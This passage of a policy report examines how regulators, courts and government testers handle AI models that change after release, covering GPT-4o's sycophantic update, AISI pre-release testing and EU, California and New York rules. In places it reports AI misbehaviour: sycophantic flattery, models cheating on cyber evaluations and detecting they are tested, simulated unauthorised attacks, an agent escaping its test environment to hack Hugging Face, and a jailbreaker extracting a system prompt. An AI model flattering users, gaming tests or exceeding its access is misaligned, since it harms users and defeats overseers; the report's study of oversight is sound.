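| Late on April 27 | Updated GPT-4o with new instructions meant to curb the flattery |
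| April 28–29 | Updated or earlier GPT-4o, as OpenAI reversed the rollout |

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when other metrics look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

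### What a regulator could have done

The episode lasted about five days, while even NHTSA's old target for a preliminary evaluation was 120 days. An advance notice rule like FedRAMP's would probably not have helped, because a company that expects a subtle change would classify it as routine.

A regulator could have been more useful before the launch by checking that OpenAI had a test that could stop a release for each behaviour it publicly rules out. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's rules have an entire section on sycophancy. A test for it would have been inexpensive. If, hypothetically, the old version endorsed a user's bad plan in 5% of test conversations and the new one did so in 15%, a test using about 140 conversations with each version would detect the difference four times out of five. A company can run those in an afternoon.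 Users noticed the actual change within a weekend, so it was probably at least that large.

Afterwards, a regulator could have ordered OpenAI to keep the withdrawn version, the testers' comments and the results of the live comparison. It could also have asked for facts missing from OpenAI's account, such as how often the update encouraged people in a crisis. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, so the regulator could have asked whether earlier ones had changed the model in the same direction. A few months later, it could have checked whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

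There is a fair argument for leaving such episodes alone. OpenAI withdrew the update faster than any agency could have ordered it to and published an unusually frank account of the episode. Companies may publish fewer such accounts if they become evidence against them, as OpenAI's already has.

### American investigations and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in 2023. That July, The Washington Post published the FTC's 20-page demand for information, which covered false statements about people and the March 2023 bug that started the Italian case. More than three years later, the FTC appears to have published no finding.

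In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a newer inquiry begun that summer. The agency wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

The states have moved faster. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was neither. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served a subpoena on behalf of 42 states on June 12. Eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14, alleging, according to Tech Policy Press, that ChatGPT encourages delusions, gives dangerous medical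 advice, and assists or fails to discourage suicide and violence.

OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond to the 42 states "constructively" and took their concerns seriously. In response to the October suits, it pointed to "industry-leading age-specific protections" and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. It also said that the latest version of ChatGPT has more safeguards for vulnerable users (Miller, 2026, *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*).

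### Which GPT-4o?

The complaint by the Florida Attorney General (2026) lists the models behind ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5, the flagship when Florida sued. Most of its claims concern OpenAI's conduct across all of these models, such as its advertising and lack of age checks. But its account of individual harm relies heavily on GPT-4o, which it says five named users were talking to. They include Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had made a mathematical breakthrough.

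The Innovation Attorney reports in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* that OpenAI retired several variants of GPT-4o in February 2026. If so, most ChatGPT users probably no longer had access to the model at the centre of these stories when Florida filed its suit.

The name "GPT-4o" covers several versions. Florida quotes OpenAI's admission that the model "skewed toward" overly supportive answers, but OpenAI was describing the April 2025 update. According to the complaint, Raine died by April 15, more than a week before OpenAI released that update, so he must have used an earlier version. Florida can still point out that OpenAI also wrote that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Earlier versions may have had a milder form of the same fault, and testing them could show how much milder.

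The Innovation Attorney also describes a theory that states might use, that OpenAI released the update knowing its pursuit of approval conflicted with accuracy. OpenAI's account does not go that far. The company admits to overruling testers who sensed that something was wrong, which is closer to carelessness than to knowledge. Internal messages could show that it knew more.

### Keeping old versions as evidence

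Raine's family sued in August 2025, four months after OpenAI withdrew the flattering update. In the United States, a company generally has to keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but if it updates its product often, a version can be gone before anyone knows it did harm.

Chat logs are the most direct evidence of what a user saw. Adler found from Brooks's logs that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. The logs can't show whether another version would have done the same, or how often the same version would. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so an investigator needs to run the same conversation many times on the old model. If it gave no harmful answer in 150 attempts, the rule of three would put the failure rate for that conversation below about 2%.

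Besides the model file, a faithful test needs the user's saved memories and settings, and the system prompt, which contains the hidden instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27, before it withdrew the update, so two people who complained about the same model a day apart may have used it with different system prompts.

Outsiders can only guess at these details. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt from the updated GPT-4o, which he compared with the prompt after the rollback. He found changes that might explain the flattery, whereas OpenAI attributed it mainly to training. Prompts extracted this way can also be inaccurate, so OpenAI's archived prompts would be much better evidence.

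Old models are cheap to store. A two-terabyte file costs roughly $50 a month at ordinary cloud prices. OpenAI could return to an earlier GPT-4o within about a day, so it must keep at least some old versions. Running one years later would take more effort because the software and chips around it will have changed.

Logs are harder to keep because they contain people's private conversations. In the New York Times's copyright suit, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to users. A reasonable compromise would be to keep every released model and system prompt, but logs only of conversations that someone has reported or the company's monitoring has flagged.

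### Punishing the past and ordering the future

A company can be penalised for past conduct even if it has since changed the product. Florida's consumer law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation against anyone who "is willfully using, or has willfully used" an unlawful practice. According to the complaint, tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If a court found a wilful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. OpenAI's point about the latest version's safeguards is no defence to the charge, but it could persuade a court to lower the penalty, as the Garante did.

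Federal law gives the FTC less power to act on past conduct. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and the law it uses to seek injunctions in federal court covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the rules. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC case about conduct that had ended years earlier because the agency had not shown that a new violation was coming. A company that has retired the offending model could make the same argument. The FTC would then have to show that the company still follows the practice behind the model, such as rewarding a model for pleasing users without testing for the consequences.

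An order about a company's future conduct must also be specific about what it requires. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court struck down an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonably designed" data security programme. The court found that the order did not prohibit any specific act and gave judges no clear standard for enforcing it.

A specific order about a chatbot can become obsolete quickly. OpenAI could obey a ban on using thumbs-up ratings as a reward signal and still produce the same flattery with a different signal. A ban on a result, such as "do not encourage self-harm", would last longer, but no current model can meet it perfectly. In 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a failure that affected one user in a million each week would affect about 500 people a week. A judge would have to set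 an acceptable failure rate and decide who measures it and on which test conversations. Those conversations would become less reliable as a test with repeated use, as test sets do for medical AI.

Most of the Italian measures of 2023 concerned notices, forms and age checks. Such orders are easier to write because an official can inspect these things without knowing anything about the model. One measure instead asked OpenAI to let people correct false statements about themselves, or have the data deleted if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction and offered a request form. It later said that when it could not correct an error, it blocked the person's information from ChatGPT's answers.

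Even when an order is easy to carry out, a company may apply it only in the country that issued it. After the Garante's order, OpenAI arranged for an outside company, Yoti, to verify the ages of users in Italy only. Three years later, Florida alleged in a complaint that the free version of ChatGPT had no age check.

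## Government testing of frontier models before release

Regulators began investigating ChatGPT only after its release, but the British and American governments now test some frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, before the public can use them. Testers get one version of a model for a limited period. The developer may keep training the model in the meantime, so the released version may differ from the one tested.

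### Access by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, evaluated more than 30 models in its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 the Trump administration, which calls AI "super intelligence", renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The two bodies began by jointly testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

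Both depend on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says that the agreements cover tests before and after release, and that developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

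A company can stop cooperating with pre-release testing. In July 2026 the British government told Parliament that AISI was already getting recent core models before release (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). Two months later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time it had bypassed AISI (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). By September 25 there were reports that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI either (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Any break with OpenAI was at most partial, since on December 1 AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, which would normally need the developer's help.

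The US centre has a different problem, its independence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and the administration planned to move three of them there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

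### What the testers do, and what they publish

AISI tests how well models can hack, how much they help with biology and chemistry, how far they can act alone, how well their safeguards hold and how strongly they influence people. Its cyber tests are the best documented. In the simpler ones, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. In the harder ones, called cyber ranges, AISI puts the model inside a simulated company network and counts how many attack steps it completes. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

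Neither body usually publishes how many days it had to test a model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test new models, compared with months for GPT-4. Long tests are hard to fit into a few days. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, for each attempt at The Last Ones, so ten attempts can use a billion.

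AISI shared its results mainly with the government and the companies until December 2025, when it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report. In 2026 it has published separate reports on several models. Some results also appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and limits. The card for GPT-5.5 has sections on tests by the British and American bodies. But the developer writes the card and probably has a lot of influence over how much of a government's results it includes.

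The US centre's public model assessments from 2026 appear to cover only Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and, jointly with AISI, Kimi K3. DeepSeek and Z.ai, the company behind GLM, publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine what a model does. The centre could therefore test the same file that everyone else downloads, and anyone can repeat its work. The public has no access to the weights of the American models the centre tests before release, or to the results of those tests.

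The centre has continued to publish some research, although the Associated Press reported in November that it had stopped. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out after the model's release in mid-August, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on new draft guidance until February 2027. The White House has been more secretive about its own programme. In August it finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities without saying what it would measure or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires testing the final version of a model.

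### When the tested version was not the released one

The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected companies on April 7, 2026, so that they could find weaknesses in important software. AISI had tested a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during its development. It then received a newer checkpoint, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported new results in May. The table uses those results and a figure from gentic.news, a minor news site, for the earlier checkpoint's performance on The Last Ones.

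| Cyber range | Earlier checkpoint | Newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (corporate network) | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

These counts are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time on The Last Ones and 11% of the time on Cooling Tower. To reliably tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint.

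*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives more evidence of the gap. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. The version that companies received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, which was two or three months ahead. The work between the two checkpoints was therefore equivalent to perhaps four months of ordinary progress across the industry. Epoch AI also found that the shared name had misled people. Some who argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were right about the early version, but the companies had the later one.

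AISI described the gap openly, writing that "later iterations of the same model can also meaningfully change our estimates" of what the best models can do. The technical paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) specifies that its tests used the newer of the two checkpoints. But readers of the first assessment, published in April, could not tell how much stronger the companies' version was.

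A later version can also score lower. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at medium reasoning effort. OpenAI had changed the model and given it less computing power, and the two scores aren't enough to separate the effects of these changes.

Developers also release variants that they have only partly tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats most results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model running several lines of work in parallel. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that this setting could change the risk. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading computing power over parallel attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks with many steps in a live system. If Pro behaves the same way, GPT-5.5's results are a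 more reliable guide to Pro's hacking ability than to its expert knowledge in biology or medicine.

### What can change after the test

A frontier model reaches its users as part of a larger product, and the developer can change any part of it:

| Part | Example of a change after testing |
|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further |
| System prompt | The developer rewrites it, as OpenAI did to curb GPT-4o's flattery |
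| Safeguards | A filter for dangerous requests becomes stricter or looser |
| Tools | The model gains web access or can run code |
| Scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop | The scaffold starts summarising earlier work, so the model can continue for longer |
| Reasoning effort | The model may use more tokens before it has to answer |

The best-measured effect is that of token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model attempted each task five times without feedback and five times while being told whether its answers were right. The budgets were 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. The team also reused AISI's data from two cyber tests.

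*More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of this work, reports that raising the token budget from one million to 10 million improved performance on the software tasks by about 25%. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrower cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. Extra tokens hardly helped on the medical benchmark, probably because a model can check whether its code runs but can't check its medical advice in the same way.

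AISI also estimates a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in the set was 12 hours. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months, and at that rate the sevenfold difference equals about 13 months of progress. A customer who pays for more tokens could therefore get abilities that a test with fewer tokens missed, without any change to the model.

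There is less evidence on the other parts. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises AISI's 2025 report as finding that better scaffolds and tools consistently raised cyber scores. AISI found in April 2026 that the way users phrase a question affects how much a model flatters them, so a new system prompt could plausibly matter as much. For protein-design models, AISI found that removing dangerous data before training works as a safeguard, but that users who train the released model further may undo it.

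Safeguards are the easiest part to separate, because testers can ask for them to be turned off. AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. Another AI system simulated the setting, so no real computers were at risk. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that results with safeguards off do not reflect the public product. These results remain useful when the developer changes a filter, because they never depended on it. A test of the safeguards themselves goes out of date when either the filter or the model changes.

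### Different behaviour under one name

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which were sold under the same name. They first reported that its accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. They thought GPT-4 had mostly changed its default answer. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also counted code as failing if it did not run exactly as written, and the June version had started adding formatting marks around its code.

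Chen and his co-authors repeated the test with a mix of prime and composite numbers, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51% in three months. A model that always gave the same answer would get about 50% on an even mix, which fits the critics' explanation. The study showed that a model's behaviour could change sharply in that time under the same name, but it showed much less about whether GPT-4 had become less capable. The change in behaviour was enough to cause trouble for a company whose software depended on GPT-4's answers.

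A model's behavior can change even if its weights stay the same. In August and September 2025, three bugs in the software that serves Anthropic's models made Claude's answers worse. One bug sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on August 5 and 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Anthropic admitted that its own tests had missed the problems users were reporting. Testing the same weights in July would not have revealed the bugs' effects.

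A good result for one model also may not carry over to its successor. In newer work, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set, even though they were better on average. Testers can easily miss these declines if they rerun only a few tasks after an update or look only at the average score.

### What a snapshot can support

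A snapshot works best as a baseline. If testers keep the tasks, token budget and scaffold the same, they can compare this year's model with last year's. AISI therefore still uses its cap of 2.5 million tokens to track trends, although it knows that results under the cap understate what models can do.

Setting an upper bound on the risk is much harder, because a test result is usually a lower bound on what the model can do. It gets close to an upper bound only if the testers turned off the safeguards, gave the model a good scaffold, kept raising the budget until the score stopped rising, and ran enough attempts. If a model fails a cyber range in all ten attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still 26%. If the true rate is 10%, all ten attempts will fail about 35% of the time, but an attacker who makes 50 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

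A model's behaviour during a test can also distort the result. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is. In an April experiment, an AI agent inside AISI's isolated test system identified which organisation was running it, despite measures to prevent this. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it does with customers.

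A careful test of one version can support a claim like "on this date, with these tools and this budget, this version could complete this attack in six of ten attempts". It can also support a decision to delay a release or add safeguards. It is poor evidence about later versions, about risks that nobody tested for, and about how often the product harms people in use. Measuring how often it harms people requires data from use, as it did for Waymo and the school buses.

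### When developers decide to test again

Frontier developers publish frameworks describing when they will test for dangerous abilities. Early frameworks used numerical triggers based on effective compute, the computing power spent on training, adjusted for better methods. In 2023, OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Anthropic planned to test whenever it rose fourfold, or every three months. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model.

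These triggers have since become looser:

| Developer | Early trigger | Later approach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Effective compute more than doubles (2023) | A new frontier model, a change in use that makes an earlier assessment no longer apply, or an update with unexpectedly large gains (2025) |
| Anthropic | Effective compute rises fourfold, or three months pass (2023) | Fourfold rise in risky areas, or six months of accumulated improvements (2024), then risk reports every three to six months (2026) |
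| Google DeepMind | Sixfold rise, or three months of fine-tuning (2024) | Regular testing, with no fixed multiple (2025) |

There are good reasons to give up the fixed compute multiples. The difference between the two Mythos checkpoints probably involved far less than a fourfold increase in compute, and adding a tool or raising the token budget doesn't change training compute at all. OpenAI's 2025 wording covers such changes, including new features and access to fine-tuning, but it depends on the company's judgement, much as NRC's rule depends on the plant operator's. A company also can't identify an "unexpectedly large" gain without testing. A developer could avoid this problem by running a small automatic test on every version and saving the expensive tests for versions whose scores change.

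Google DeepMind's framework also sets an alert level below the dangerous one, so that the company gets a warning before its next round of tests. The faster models improve, the lower the alert level has to be. Suppose a developer tests every six months, time horizons double every 4.7 months, and the developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 12-hour hacking tasks. Time horizons grow about 2.4 times in six months, so the alert level has to be about five hours. Even then, the alert comes too late if the tests use too small a budget.

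Outsiders have few ways to check whether a developer retested a model when its own framework called for it. In September 2026 President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor them. A company that skips such a retest may face no penalty beyond criticism, except where newer laws in the EU, California and New York require it to follow its framework.

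## The EU, California and New York: duties that follow a frontier model after release

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now turn some of the developers' testing promises into legal duties. All three require developers of large models to assess a significantly changed version, or publish information about it, when they release it. None requires developers to wait for permission, and each lets them decide, at least at first, whether a change is significant.

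| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model under the law | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

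### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build on them. Its heaviest duties for these models apply to the ones with "systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The European Commission says these duties apply to only a small number of companies.

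The Act states the duties in a few lines, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in the detail. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply, although signing is not conclusive proof. Those that don't sign have to show compliance some other way. CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices".

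Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model that its developer later retrains as the same model, so an old model may keep the 2027 deadline through several updates.

### When a developer must report a change

Before release, a developer that has signed the Code writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It also lists the versions on the market, includes the system prompt, and outlines the developer's plans for developing the model over the next six months. NHTSA had to ask Tesla for its planned Autopilot changes in a special letter, whereas the AI Office should receive a similar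 forecast routinely.

The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include further training, access to more tools, more computation for each task, a new kind of use and a serious incident. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full new risk assessment and the updated report before customers get the new version.

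Small changes can add up even if none seems material. If each monthly update lengthens the tasks a model can complete by 10%, the model handles tasks 1.8 times as long after six months. The Code therefore also requires a new report every six months for a developer's most capable models. The developer can skip it if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model.

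Between reports, the developer runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute or an expansion to a wider group of users. The developer must also monitor the model in use and give independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, including a copy with the fewest safeguards.

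Signatories to the Code must include outside evaluators in a full assessment unless they cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar enough to an earlier one. In Britain and the United States, outside testing is voluntary. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly gave its outside testers only days.

### Lighter treatment for similar models

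For each risk, a developer can treat a new model as similarly safe or safer by comparing it with a "safe reference model". The reference must have been through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code. The new model must not create a materially different way for harm to happen, must not outscore the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks by more than a "negligible margin of error", and must have no known difference that would materially raise the risk.

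The benchmark condition is hard to apply because equally capable models can score differently by chance. Suppose two such models each take ten benchmarks of 200 questions and get about half right. Their scores will typically differ by about five points on each benchmark, and the new model will usually beat the old one by about eight points on at least one of the ten. A developer that reads "negligible" strictly would then almost never qualify, while one that reads it loosely could dismiss a real gain as noise. Reducing the typical chance difference to one point would take about 5,000 questions per benchmark.

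The Code also lets a developer disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk. The text doesn't appear to stop a developer from using each newly assessed model as the reference for the next, so minor gains could accumulate, much as small increases in dose can at a nuclear plant. As a safeguard, the developer must justify each comparison in the Model Report, where the AI Office can trace the comparisons back.

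### Incident reports

Under the Code, the time limit for first reporting an incident starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

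The report must identify the model involved, and its final version must also analyse the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. Samwald and colleagues warn that such information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer learns of an incident, so developers need to record it beforehand. Developers must keep incident records for at least five years, and documentation of tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release. The Code does not appear to require them to keep the old model, so the AI Office could have a full description of a version that nobody can run any more.

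### The Commission's powers and their first use

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, access and test a model, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a developer doesn't have to wait for an evaluation. A recall should work well if the model runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. It would do little about copies people have already downloaded.

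The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents model developers. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the companies.

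Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission its first difficult case. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, and the OpenAI agent was still in testing. The Code is broader and also covers development before release.

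Asked about OpenAI's agents on September 11, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also reports that the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU. The AI Office may well know, since the Model Report is supposed to list them. Outsiders lack this information, as NHTSA did when it could not tell which Teslas had the poor-visibility update.

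The Commission appears to have announced no fine, recall or finding by early December, but it is preparing for cases that could last years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years. A developer could therefore still be fined for an offending model that it replaced long ago.

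### "Substantial modification", and who becomes the provider

The AI Act applies the term "substantial modification" to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores exams, but not to general-purpose models. Article 3 defines it as a change to a system already in use that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the rules) and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

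Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications and documents at the first assessment that it will retrain the software every quarter on new applications, within stated accuracy limits. It can do so without another assessment. If it later adds a feature that scores video interviews, it probably needs one.

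This resembles FDA's change control plans, but FDA reviews the plan before sale. For most of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, the provider does the assessment itself, so no outsider checks whether the list of planned changes is too broad. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, and Mätzler does not include them among the rules that start in August 2026.

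Someone who changes another company's product can take over that company's legal duties. Under Article 25, a business that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one, becomes its provider. For general-purpose models, the Commission's 2025 guidelines set a rough test, under which a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵.

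Few companies outside the leading laboratories could afford that much compute, so the threshold excludes ordinary businesses that adapt a model to their own data. But compute is the wrong measure for safety, because removing the safeguards from a downloadable model can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, far below the threshold.

### California: the developer defines a big change

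SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so an update can bring a model under the law. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the threshold if retraining added 2 × 10²⁵. A developer that trains more efficiently can keep even a very capable model below the threshold and outside the law.

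Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", a phrase the law does not define. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report by the release date, with the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

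A developer can also change its definition, and then has 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons. It could therefore loosen the definition and release an update the same day, before explaining the change. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures.

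Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The office's reporting form has to cover only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally, so the office doesn't have to ask which version of the model was involved.

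SB 53 omits stricter duties that were in an earlier bill, SB 1047, including annual outside audits and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It is hard to tell how the weaker law has worked in its first year because incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The state's first summary of the reports is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

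### New York: similar duties, shorter deadlines

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the text with one modelled on California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets the same compute threshold as California's law, requires the same transparency report, and also leaves developers to define a substantial modification.

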